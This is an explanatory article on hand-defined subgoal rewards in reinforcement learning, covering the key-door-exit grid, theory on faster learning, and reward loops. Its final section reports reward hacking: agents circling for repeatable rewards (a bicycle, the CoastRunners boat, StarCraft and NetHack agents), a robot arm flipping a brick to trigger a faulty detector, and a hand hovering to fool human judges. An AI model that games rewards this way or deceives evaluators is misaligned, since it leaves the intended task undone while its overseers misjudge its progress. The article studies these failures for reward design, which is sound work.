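# Hand-Defined Subgoal Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

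## What is a subgoal reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error rather than by showing it the correct actions. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought in more reward. It tends to learn well when informative rewards arrive often, and badly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. Designers therefore often add subgoal rewards, which the agent receives for reaching intermediate points they have chosen on the way to the goal, such as picking up a key before opening a door.

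### The key, the door and the exit

The Farama Foundation's MiniGrid is a collection of simple grid worlds on which researchers test learning algorithms. In one of them, *Door Key*, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and then reach a green square, the exit.

The state is the full description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the key is, whether the agent holds it, and whether the door is open. The details about the key and the door matter because an agent facing the locked door is a few steps from success only if it holds the key.

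An action is a single move. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) uses custom-built key-and-door grids with five actions: go forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a key, and open a door. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be a lookup table or a neural network, and it can be partly random. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the agent reaches the exit or runs out of steps.

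In the standard version of the puzzle, the agent receives a reward only for reaching the exit, and none for the key or the door. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this reward as 1 − 0.9 × t/t_max, where t is the number of steps the agent took and t_max is the step limit. An agent that reaches the exit in a tenth of the allowed steps receives 0.91, and one that reaches it at the limit receives 0.1. Zhai and colleagues use +10 for the exit, which is easier to calculate with.

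The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Suppose the agent picks up the key with its 5th action, opens the door with its 9th and steps onto the exit with its 14th. If γ is 0.9, each step of delay costs a reward a tenth of its remaining worth, and the return from the start is

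0.9¹³ × 10 ≈ 2.5

(The exponent is 13 rather than 14 because a reward for the first action is not discounted.) An agent that took 30 steps would have a return of about 0.5.

An exercise in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), shows why discounting matters. A robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and zero at all other times, with no discounting. It never gets better at escaping, because a quick escape and a very slow one both have a return of exactly 1. Elsewhere, the book mentions a common alternative, a reward of −1 for every step before the escape, which gives slower escapes a lower return.

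The value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from then on if it follows a given policy. For the policy that walks the 14-step route, the value is 2.5 at the starting state, 4.3 just after the agent picks up the key (nine steps from the exit), and 6.6 just after it opens the door (five steps from the exit). The value rises along the route even though the agent has not yet received any reward. The same states have lower values under a policy that acts at random, because that policy reaches the exit late or not at all. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate such values from experience. Sutton and Barto stress that a sensible agent picks actions that lead to high value, which need not be the actions with the highest immediate reward.

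### Two difficulties with a sparse reward

A new agent does not know these values, so it typically starts with estimates near zero and acts more or less at random. If the reward is sparse, meaning it comes rarely and often only when the agent completes the whole task, the agent faces two separate difficulties.

One problem is exploration, because the agent has to find the reward before it can learn from it. With five actions there are 5¹⁴ different sequences of 14 actions, about 6 billion, and hardly any of them fetch the key, open the door and finish on the exit. Success is much more likely in a real episode, because the agent has more than 14 steps and many clumsy routes also work, but the odds worsen quickly as the grid grows. Until the first success, every episode has a return of zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. The Farama Foundation describes the puzzle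 as difficult for classical algorithms because of the sparse reward.

The other is credit assignment, working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. If the agent does stumble onto the exit after 200 steps, the same reward follows both the essential step of picking up the key and the unnecessary circling in the corner before it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

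Either difficulty can occur without the other. If a combination lock has 10,000 codes and the agent gets one guess per episode, finding the reward takes thousands of attempts, but once the lock opens, it is clear which action opened it. Pignatelli and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which the agent chooses between two actions at every step, but the first choice alone decides whether a reward of 1 arrives at the end. An agent that acts at random finds this reward about half the time, so exploration is easy. The hard part is learning that the later actions, which also came before the reward, made no difference.

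The key-door-exit grid has both difficulties. A reward for finding the key helps with both, because an agent acting randomly finds the key far more often than the exit, and fewer actions lie between the start and the reward.

### The definition, and four choices for the designer

Write r(s, a, s') for the original reward when action a takes the agent from state s to state s'. A designer who adds subgoal rewards replaces it with

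r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + b_i when the step reaches subgoal i,

and leaves it at r(s, a, s') for every other step. The number b_i is the payment for subgoal i. In their key-and-door grids Zhai and colleagues set it to 2 for each key picked up and each door opened, and kept 10 for the exit. On the 14-step route with γ = 0.9 this gives:

| Event | Step | Reward, exit only | Reward with subgoals |
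|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Opens the door | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Reaches the exit | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Discounted return from the start | | 2.5 | 4.7 |

The return has nearly doubled, but the agent has walked the same route, so a rising return under r' does not by itself show that the agent is getting better at the task. To measure improvement, the designer must still count how often the agent reaches the exit.

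Replacing r with r' changes the reward values but leaves the environment and the learning algorithm the same, which is probably much of the method's appeal. The designer still has four decisions to make in the one-line formula for r'.

She has to choose which subgoals to pay for. In the grid this is easy, since every route to the exit passes through the key and then the door. Many tasks are less tidy. One of the mazes in Zhai and colleagues has three routes to the exit, each behind its own series of locked doors, so payments for doors can also affect which route the agent settles on. (Sutton and Barto advise against paying for subgoals at all, with chess as their example.)

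The designer also needs a detector that decides whether the agent has reached the subgoal. In a simulator, a line of code can check whether the agent holds the key. A robot in a real corridor would need a sensor or a trained model, and either can be wrong. Even in the simulator, the designer has to word the condition carefully. "The agent holds the key" is true at every step after the pickup, so a detector that used this condition would give the reward of 2 at each of those steps. "The agent did not hold the key in s and holds it in s'" is true only at the step the designer meant to reward, when the agent picks up the key.

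The size of each subgoal reward also matters. With the figures in the table, an agent that fetches the key, opens the door and then waits until time runs out has a return of about 2.2, compared with 4.7 for an agent that finishes the task. With other figures, waiting could have the higher return. Large subgoal rewards do occur in practice. Zhai and colleagues quote the rewards that OpenAI used for its agent in the video game Dota 2: 5 for winning the match, between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, and 6 for destroying a barracks.

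A one-way subgoal cannot be undone, so the agent can earn its reward at most once per episode. In the grids of Zhai and colleagues, for example, the agent cannot drop a key and an open door cannot lock again. If the agent could drop the key and pick it up again, the designer would have to decide whether the second pickup counts. If it doesn't, the state must include a record of past rewards, because otherwise r' would no longer depend only on s, a and s'. The Dota 2 rewards include repeatable events, such as gaining gold and experience, but at tiny rates of 0.006 and 0.002.

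### Three methods that are easy to confuse with it

A dense reward gives information at many steps along the way, and the most familiar kind measures distance. Sutton and Barto give the example of a walking robot that receives, at each time step, a reward in proportion to its forward motion. Subgoal rewards are much sparser than this. In the 14-step route the agent gets three payments and eleven zeros. They also rest on a different sort of knowledge, a list of events instead of a measure of closeness. The grid shows why that can matter. Suppose the designer paid the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the exit, and the key lay in the far corner, away from the door. Every step towards the key would then look like a step backwards. (Designers can put a distance payment into a special form, potential-based shaping, that leaves the best policies unchanged.)

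A curriculum changes the task and can leave the reward unchanged. The agent practises on an easy version, then on harder ones. Grid worlds suit this well because their size is adjustable, which is why *Online Optimization of Curriculum Learning Schedules using Evolutionary Optimization* (2024) uses the key-and-door puzzle as a test bed. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, a related puzzle with the key hidden in another room, comes in several increasing sizes for the same purpose. In a tiny grid, a random agent finds the exit fairly soon, and what it learns there may carry over to a larger one. The designer doesn't need to reward the agent for picking up the key, but does need easier versions of the task, which are much easier to create in a simulator than in a real building. The word "shaping" causes some confusion because the psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for training animals through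 gradually harder demands, which is closer to a curriculum, while in reinforcement learning "reward shaping" usually means adding rewards to the original ones.

Hierarchical methods also divide a task at its subgoals, but they divide the agent as well. One sub-policy learns to fetch the key, another learns to open the door, and a higher-level policy chooses which one acts. With subgoal rewards, there is a single policy and a single return. In the simplest hierarchical design, the key-fetching sub-policy finishes once it holds the key, so it gains nothing from ending up near the door. When a single policy is trained on r', its return also includes the later rewards for the door and the exit, so picking up a key near the door has a higher value than picking up one far from it. Zhai and colleagues point out that their one-way subgoals resemble the exit states where a 2020 hierarchical analysis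 by Wen and colleagues divides a large problem into smaller ones.

### Open-ended tasks

Everything so far assumes that somebody can list the subgoals. For the grid, the list is short and certain. It is nearly as clear for two video games. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to collect a key and unlock a door to get further. In Dota 2, three towers block each road to the enemy's base.

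An open-ended task has no predetermined list of the stages or forms that a good solution may take. Writing a short story that readers will enjoy is a clear example. A designer could reward an agent for introducing a character, setting up a conflict and resolving it, but some good stories leave the conflict unresolved, and many dull stories do all three.

The board game Go is a borderline case. Its rules are fixed and its result is clear, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss in the systems that Zhai and colleagues cite. But when they sort tasks by whether one-way subgoals exist, Go does not qualify, because what would count as a subgoal "remains ambiguous". A plain maze does not qualify either, because the agent can return to any square it has visited.

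Open-endedness is different from reward sparsity. The key-door-exit grid has a very sparse reward but is not open-ended. A story-writing agent that got a reader's score after every paragraph would have a dense reward, but its task would still be open-ended.

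## How do subgoal rewards speed up learning?

Rewarding the agent for picking up the key helps with both exploration and credit assignment. Simple cases show how large each gain can be, which is useful because researchers often take the difficulty of sparse rewards for granted. According to *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), only a handful of studies define reward sparsity, let alone explain why it is a problem.

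### Finding the first reward

In a task with five stages, an agent that acts at random might pass each stage with probability 0.1, and failing any stage ends the episode. If the only reward comes after stage five, the agent has to pass all five stages by luck in a single episode to get it. The probability of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so the agent needs 100,000 episodes on average to see the reward once.

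Now suppose the designer rewards the agent at the end of every stage, and that one reward is enough for the agent to pass that stage every time from then on. The first stage takes about 10 episodes. After that, the agent always reaches the second stage, which takes about 10 more, and so on, for a total of about 5 × 10 = 50 episodes. If there are n stages and an untrained agent passes each with probability p, the expected number of episodes falls from 1/pⁿ to n/p. With ten stages and p = 0.1, it falls from 10 billion to 100.

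The most optimistic assumption is that the agent learns a stage from one success. If it needs 20 successes per stage, the total rises from 50 episodes to 1,000. The total also rises if the agent sometimes fails stages it has already learned, because it then doesn't always reach the stage it is working on. If it passes each learned stage 90% of the time, the total rises from 50 to about 62, and if it passes each only half the time, the total is 310. All of these totals are far below 100,000, but the comparison is a little unfair because the 100,000 figure assumes that an agent without subgoal rewards acts at random until its first reward. Many algorithms explore more efficiently, for instance by giving the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

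Subgoal rewards speed up learning most when they divide the task into equally hard stages, as the five here do. If the designer gives a subgoal reward only at the end of stage three, the agent needs about 1,000 episodes to earn it and another 100 to get through the last two stages, so the longest stretch without a reward takes up nearly all of the time.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) proves a similar drop from exponential to linear growth in the amount of training needed, using formulas with two numbers, n₁ and n₂. The expected amount is at least 2^n₁ − 1 with the task reward alone, n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) with an added bonus for exploring, and at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 with both the bonus and a learned shaping reward. If both numbers are 10, the three figures are 1,023, 220 and 22. The learned shaping reward starts to help after the first successful attempt, whereas hand-written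 subgoal rewards can guide the agent before it has ever finished the task, because the designer supplies the knowledge in advance.

### Passing value back from the exit

To study credit assignment separately from exploration, it helps to look at value iteration, a method that already knows where every action leads and what it pays, and only has to work out the values. It starts with a value of zero for every state and then recalculates all the states together, in repeated sweeps:

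V_{k+1}(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a, s') + γ V_k(s') ]

The new value of a state is the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted old value of the next state that any available action gives.

If the 14-step route through the key-door-exit grid is the shortest one and reaching the exit gives a reward of 10, the first sweep assigns a value of 10 to states one step from the exit and leaves all others at zero. With γ = 0.9, the second sweep assigns 9 to states two steps away. After k sweeps, a state d steps from the exit has the value γ^(d−1) × 10 if d is at most k, and zero otherwise. Value therefore spreads back one step per sweep, and an agent at the start has no nonzero values to guide it until the 14th.

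Payments of 2 for the key and the door give value two more places to spread from. With γ = 0.9, the values at three points on the route develop like this:

| Sweeps | Start, exit only | Has key, exit only | Door open, exit only | Start, with subgoals | Has key, with subgoals | Door open, with subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
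| 9 | 0 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| 14 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

After five sweeps the start has a value of 1.3, all of it from the key. The exit is 14 steps away and has not affected the start's value yet. Even so, an agent that always moves to the most promising next state will already finish the task, although the start's value takes 14 sweeps to settle at 4.7. The agent walks to the key because the values rise in that direction, then to the door for the same reason, and then to the exit, whose value has already spread back as far as the door.

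Zhai and colleagues proved this in general. Write D(x, y) for the smallest number of steps from x to y. With a reward only at the goal, the agent succeeds after D(start, goal) sweeps. With N one-way subgoals that every route visits in the same order, it succeeds after

max { D(start, subgoal 1), D(subgoal 1, subgoal 2), …, D(subgoal N, goal) }

sweeps, which is the longest gap between neighbours on the list. In their illustration, a walled grid of 16 squares with two subgoals, the number falls from 8 to 3. The agent follows the shortest path under either reward, so in this setting the extra speed costs nothing in quality.

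The formula also implies that the designer gains most by breaking up the longest gap, as in the five-stage calculation. The key-door-exit grid has gaps of 5, 4 and 5 steps. Another reward halfway between the door and the exit would not reduce the number of sweeps, because the five-step gap before the key would remain.

The proof rests on several assumptions besides the fixed order. Every action must have a certain outcome, all the subgoals must pay the same amount, and no reward may be negative. Zhai and colleagues expect that they could extend their analysis to unequal payments by setting bounds on them, but they left that and random outcomes for later work. (When several routes lead to the goal, they find that subgoal rewards still tend to save computation, though the agent may settle on a longer route.)

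A learning agent also has to discover the rewards for itself. Zhai and colleagues therefore tested Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. After every step, it updates only the estimate for the action the agent has just taken. One test used a maze with a single path, where the agent received 10 for the exit and, in one version, 1 for each marked square along the way. The other used the grid with three routes behind locked doors. For each entry below they trained 100 agents and counted how many reached the exit:

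| Task | Training episodes | Successes, exit only | Successes, with subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-path maze | 18 | 6 | 59 |
| Single-path maze | 24 | 7 | 82 |
| Single-path maze | 30 | 6 | 95 |
| Single-path maze | 36 | 10 | 100 |
| Three-route grid | 40 | 3 | 90 |
| Three-route grid | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Three-route grid | 120 | 43 | 100 |
| Three-route grid | 160 | 74 | 100 |

Three neural-network algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) showed the same pattern. An agent that finds a reward early also has a short path to learn from, so these results combine the two gains and don't show how much each contributed.

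### Four ways to reward Pac-Man

The same paper compares good and bad reward designs in a small experiment with the video game Pac-Man, where the player wins by eating every food pellet in a maze and loses if a ghost catches Pac-Man. Zhai and colleagues used a one-ghost version from a Berkeley computer science course, in which the ghost chases Pac-Man along the shortest path. All four designs gave a reward of 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, but they differed in the rewards for eating a pellet and for surviving each step.

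After each amount of training they let the agent play 100 test games, choosing the action with the highest estimate every time. They repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results over the 1,000 games. Each row gives the win rates after a certain number of training episodes:

| Training episodes | No pay for food | 1 per pellet | 10 per pellet | 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived |
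|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 33.0% | 57.8% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 78.0% | 93.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 89.5% | 92.6% | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 93.7% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 7.7% |
| 2,500 | 96.0% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 12.9% |

Rewarding the agent for eating food mostly makes it learn faster. Among the three agents that get no reward for surviving, the one that gets 10 per food pellet wins 93.6% of its games after 1,000 episodes, the one that gets 1 per pellet wins 78.0%, and the one that gets nothing for food wins almost none. They pass 90% by the tests at 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 episodes, respectively, and by 2,500 episodes all three are close to 97%. The remaining difference of about two points at the end may not mean much, since the table gives only averages over ten training runs and doesn't show how much the runs varied.

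The agent in the last column earns 1 per pellet plus a steady reward for staying alive, and after 2,500 episodes it wins only 12.9% of its games. Zhai and colleagues report that it concentrates on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and eventually gets caught. Eating a pellet is a one-way subgoal because the pellet is gone afterwards, whereas the agent can survive a step again and again. In another of their examples, a tiny grid, a large repeatable reward keeps the agent from ever going to the goal.

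The fixed-order theorem does not apply to Pac-Man, because the player can eat the pellets in many orders, so the experiment supports the general idea rather than the formula. The first design is also less sparse than a reward for the exit alone, because the agent learns something about the ghost from the penalty for losing well before its first win.

### When equal payments slow the agent down

A designer can also speed up learning without subgoals by penalizing the agent for every step. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) builds on a 1993 analysis of this by Koenig and Simmons, which covered Q-learning with deterministic outcomes and estimates that start at zero. If only the goal gives a reward, the learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If each step carries a penalty of 1, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions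 times the square of the number of states. An action's estimate drops below zero once the agent has tried it, so untried actions look better, and the agent explores systematically without an exploration bonus.

Sowerby and colleagues compared reward designs on a chain of 60 states. The agent starts at the left end, can move left or right, and has to reach the right end. The discount factor is 0.95. They used two measures to predict which designs would help the agent learn quickly.

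The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If it is small, a slight error in the agent's estimates is enough to make the wrong action look better. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the smallest gap on the chain is 0.0024. The goal is 59 steps from the start, so its discounted value there is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, and a wasted step reduces that by a twentieth. If each step instead gives a reward of −1, a wasted step adds another −1 at the end of the walk, which lowers the value at the start by about 0.048. The gap is therefore about 20 times larger.

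The subjective discount measures how short-sighted an agent could be and still choose correctly. It is the lowest discount factor that still makes the intended policy the best one, provided that every discount factor between it and the real one does so too. (In practice, Sowerby and colleagues also required an action gap of at least 0.01, which the plain goal reward fails to reach.) As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which gives an idea of what the figures mean:

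| Reward design on the chain | Subjective discount | Rough look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | 0.925 | 13 steps |
| −1 per step, +1 at the goal | 0.924 | 13 steps |
| The same, with 19 equal subgoals | 0.951 | 20 steps |
| The same, with 19 rising subgoals | 0.823 | 6 steps |
| A separate reward for every state | 0.213 | 1 step |

The subgoals were three states apart. When every subgoal had the same reward of −0.7, slightly better than the −1 for an ordinary state, the agent learned more slowly than it did with no subgoals, only the step penalty and the goal reward. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal than when they were equal.

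This need not contradict Zhai and colleagues, whose subgoals give a reward only once, whereas the rewards on the chain depend only on the state and so recur at every visit. An agent can step off a subgoal and back onto it to collect the reward again, which probably explains why the equal rewards had to be so small. Suppose each subgoal had a reward of −0.65 instead of −0.7. An agent that kept moving between the first subgoal and the state next to it would then have a return of about −16.6, compared with about −16.7 for walking to the goal. At −0.7, walking to the goal has only a slightly higher return, so the agent needs accurate estimates of distant rewards to see the difference. When the rewards increase from one subgoal to the next, even a fairly short-sighted agent has a reason to go forward.

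Adding more rewards does not guarantee faster learning. Sowerby and colleagues tested two designs that gave each state its own reward, and the one with an action gap near zero performed much worse than the other.

Their wider evidence for the subjective discount comes from a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava square, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. They generated about 10 million random reward functions and kept the roughly 5,000 that made the intended policy the best one. All of these would eventually teach the same behaviour, but Q-learning learned it much faster with some than with others, and a low subjective discount was a reliable sign of fast learning. However, when they constructed rewards to specification, an intermediate subjective discount worked best, not the lowest. Their construction method also needs the intended policy as an input, so it is more useful for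 explaining why some rewards teach faster than for designing rewards when the solution is unknown.

### The delay before useful feedback

Long gaps between subgoals and high subjective discounts both force the agent to look far ahead to find rewards that distinguish the better action. Laud (2004) called this delay the reward horizon and made it the centre of his doctoral thesis, *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A task has a reward horizon of H if an agent that compares actions only by their rewards over the next H steps will choose nearly as well as one that considers all future rewards. In the key-door-exit grid, an agent at the start has to look 14 steps ahead if only the exit gives a reward, and five if the key and the door give rewards too.

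Laud proved a bound on learning time for an algorithm that explores only within H steps of the states it visits. The bound depends strongly on H and on the number of states a good policy is likely to visit, but not on the size of the whole environment, because the algorithm never has to learn about regions that a good policy avoids. Learning time grows exponentially with H in the worst case, but more slowly in many tasks. On a grid with four directions of movement, for example, at most 2H² + 2H + 1 squares lie within H steps, or 61 squares for H = 5 and 421 for H = 14.

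A short horizon is only useful if the nearby rewards favour the right actions. Laud points out that a designer could shorten the horizon by attaching a huge reward to a randomly chosen action, and the agent would quickly learn something worthless. The best-known theory of reward shaping deals more with this danger than with speed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the theory's guarantees as guarantees of safety, meaning that certain kinds of added reward leave the best policies unchanged. An added reward can meet such a guarantee without making learning any faster.

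To test the effect of the horizon, Laud trained Q-learning agents to cross a 100-by-100 grid from one corner to the other. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, whereas the proof by Zhai and colleagues assumes certain outcomes. Laud gave each square a score and rewarded the agent for changes in score, a form of potential-based shaping. He arranged the scores so that useful feedback arrived only after H steps, where H is the horizon. Between horizons of 1 and 10, each additional step slowed learning. At the maximum horizon of 198, the agent learned about as slowly as one with no shaping.

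Learning time grew much more slowly than exponentially as the horizon lengthened. Agents needed about 800,000 training moves to find a good route at a horizon of about 12, and about 3.5 million at a horizon of about 34, so learning time grew a little more than fourfold while the horizon nearly tripled. The trend was not perfectly smooth, and some agents with a horizon near 100 learned more slowly than agents with a longer one. Laud attributes this to the square shape of the grid, which changed how the rewards grew with distance.

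Those scores came from the true values of the squares, which a designer would not normally know, so Laud also tried rough guesses. He placed subgoals along the left and top walls, gave them scores that rose steadily towards the goal, and gave every other square a score of zero. The agents still learned faster than without shaping, and learned the best route in about the same time as agents whose subgoals had exact values. When the subgoals were four steps apart, later in training the agents' performance dropped slightly. Laud suspects the subgoals on the left wall were drawing the agent back towards the wall when it should have been heading for the goal.

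## Why do agents collect subgoal rewards instead of finishing the task?

A poorly chosen subgoal reward can do worse than slow the agent down, because it can make the agent give up on the goal altogether. Suppose the designer of the key-door-exit grid adds an action for dropping the key and changes nothing else, so that every pickup pays 2. An agent that has just picked up the key can carry on to the door and the exit, with a return of 5.8 from that point, as before. Or it can drop the key and pick it up again, over and over, for 2 on every second step. With γ = 0.9 and no step limit, the second option has a return of

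0.9 × 2 + 0.9³ × 2 + 0.9⁵ × 2 + … ≈ 9.5

The best policy under the reward r' never opens the door. An agent that learns to pick up and drop the key repeatedly is maximizing r', so more training would not lead it to open the door.

### When a loop pays better than the goal

The same comparison works for any task. Take a loop of L steps that pays b each time round, and a goal, also L steps away, that pays B once and ends the episode. Going straight to the goal has a return of γ^(L−1) × B. Looping forever has a return of

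γ^(L−1) × b × (1 + γ^L + γ^(2L) + …) = γ^(L−1) × b / (1 − γ^L)

so looping wins when

b > (1 − γ^L) × B

With γ = 0.99, L = 10 and B = 100, the threshold is about 9.6. A repeatable subgoal reward a tenth the size of the goal reward is therefore enough to keep the agent from ever finishing.

The right-hand side is the value the goal loses if the agent reaches it L steps later, so the formula compares the reward for one more loop with that loss. After the loop, the agent is back where it started and faces the same choice, so if one loop is worthwhile, the agent never has a reason to stop looping.

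The threshold falls as the agent discounts future rewards less. It is about 65 with γ = 0.9 and about 1 with γ = 0.999, and with no discounting any positive subgoal reward exceeds it. The threshold also falls as the goal gets further away. If the goal is D steps away instead of L, the threshold becomes (1 − γ^L) × γ^(D−L) × B, which is about 3.9 for D = 100 with the other values unchanged. This is a problem for designers because they most want subgoal rewards in long tasks, where even a small repeatable reward can keep the agent from finishing.

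A step limit caps the reward an agent can collect by looping. Suppose an episode lasts at most 100 steps, the loop and the route to the goal both take 10 steps, each loop gives a reward of 5, the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. An agent that loops until time runs out gets 50, and one that goes straight to the goal gets 100. An agent that can observe the time remaining can get 145 by looping nine times and using the last 10 steps to reach the goal.

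Zhai and colleagues give an extreme case in their tiny grid with a revisitable subgoal. The subgoal reward is 100, the goal reward is 10, and γ is 0.9. The agent can collect the subgoal reward at every step by walking into a wall and staying in place, so L is 1. Even if the goal were right next to the subgoal, the threshold would be only (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1, and the subgoal reward is a hundred times that. The value of staying put is 100 after one sweep of value iteration and 190 after two, and it climbs towards 1,000. The greedy agent never leaves the subgoal, no matter how many sweeps are run. To change that, the designer would have to raise the goal reward above 1,000.

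Rewards for subgoals that an agent can revisit should be small compared with the goal reward. How small depends on how often the agent can collect them. In Pac-Man, the agent could collect the survival reward at every step. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent received 0.006 per unit of gold and 5 for a win, so 1,000 units of gold were worth 6, more than winning. An opponent limits this kind of hoarding because it can end the match by winning.

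### The bicycle and the boat

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes one of the best-known early cases. The agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In the first experiments, it was rewarded for riding towards the goal and not punished for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning a reward whenever the circle brought it closer to the goal and losing nothing as it rode away. Randløv and Alstrøm add that circles of a certain size are very stable on a bicycle, so the loop was also easy to ride.

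*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a short row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring states gains 1 every two steps. After a few hundred steps, it has collected more reward than the goal could have given it.

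Unlike the bicycle agent, which was rewarded for progress, the agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) was rewarded for separate events. In the video game CoastRunners, the player races a boat around a course and scores points by hitting targets along the way, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

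*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets in the boat-racing game as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That describes the effect well, but OpenAI did not define the targets as subgoals. They were already part of the game, which was made to entertain people who knew that the point was to win the race. The boat's behavior is therefore good evidence of what repeatable rewards can do to an agent, but weaker evidence about rewards that researchers write themselves.

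The designers of a battle simulator based on the game StarCraft II rewarded agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shield points. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. According to Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, the agents learned to leave Protoss units alive, wait for their shields to recover, and damage them again. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes his account in a collection of 26 such stories. It also describes a 2021 competition on NetHack, a dungeon game so hard that agents learn nothing from a reward for winning alone. Agents typically train on the game's score instead, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold and go deeper. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monster after monster. The collection cannot show how common this behaviour is, because people don't submit stories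 about subgoal rewards that worked.

In each of these cases the environment restores what the agent has used up. Targets reappear, shields regrow and new monsters appear. As Dharna and colleagues point out, the boat would probably have behaved differently on a track with no lagoon or with the targets placed differently, so a designer cannot tell from the reward function alone whether it is safe. With the same reward, hitting a target would be a one-way subgoal on a course where the targets stayed down.

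### Stacking Lego bricks

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, used staged rewards to teach a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm had 7.5 seconds per attempt, divided into 150 steps. They compared four versions of the reward, always starting with both bricks on the table:

| What the arm received | Result |
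|---|---|
| 1 for stacked bricks | No progress |
| 0.25 for lifting the first brick, 1 for stacking | Learned to grasp, but very slowly |
| 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it, 1 for stacking | Grasped much sooner, but never got further |
| The same three, plus payments that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and the brick neared its place | Learned the whole task |

The third version left a long gap between the rewards for lifting and stacking, which the smooth rewards filled. With all the rewards, the arm learned the task in under 10 million steps, equivalent to less than 10 hours on 16 robots. The trained arm succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

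Popov and colleagues also trained the arm to stack without staged rewards. They started each practice attempt at a random point along a successful run, sometimes with the brick almost in place. The single reward for stacking was then enough, and the arm learned within 1 million steps. This required a controller that could already do the task, whereas the staged rewards required only someone who could describe the stages.

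The paper reports three failures during the trial and error of designing the stages. In one, the arm held on to the brick and would not stack it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. The arm received these rewards at every step for as long as the condition held, so holding the brick was a one-step loop. But holding the brick earned less than stacking it. An arm that lifted the brick at step 30 and held it would collect 0.25 × 120 = 30, while one that finished stacking at step 50 would collect about 100 in the remaining time. The arm probably got stuck because letting go meant an immediate loss, and it had seldom or never reached the larger reward. A subgoal reward can therefore hold an agent back during training even when finishing the task would earn far more reward.

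In another failure, the arm learned to grasp the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The detector correctly registered that the brick was off the table, but the subgoal didn't require a grasp that allowed stacking.

The third failure came from a faulty detector. The arm flipped the brick over and received the reward for grasping it because the code measured the height of the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the code measured the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. They suggest that a fuller description of a stacked brick would also require its top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to align with the top of the other brick.

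A faulty detector and a loop of repeated rewards can look alike on a training graph, because in both cases the reward goes up while the task remains undone, but they need different fixes. The boat did hit its targets, but OpenAI rewarded repeated hits as well as the first. The arm never lifted the brick, so even its first reward was a mistake.

People who judge whether a subgoal has been reached can make the same kind of mistake. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object. The experimenters had to add visual cues to help the judges see depth.

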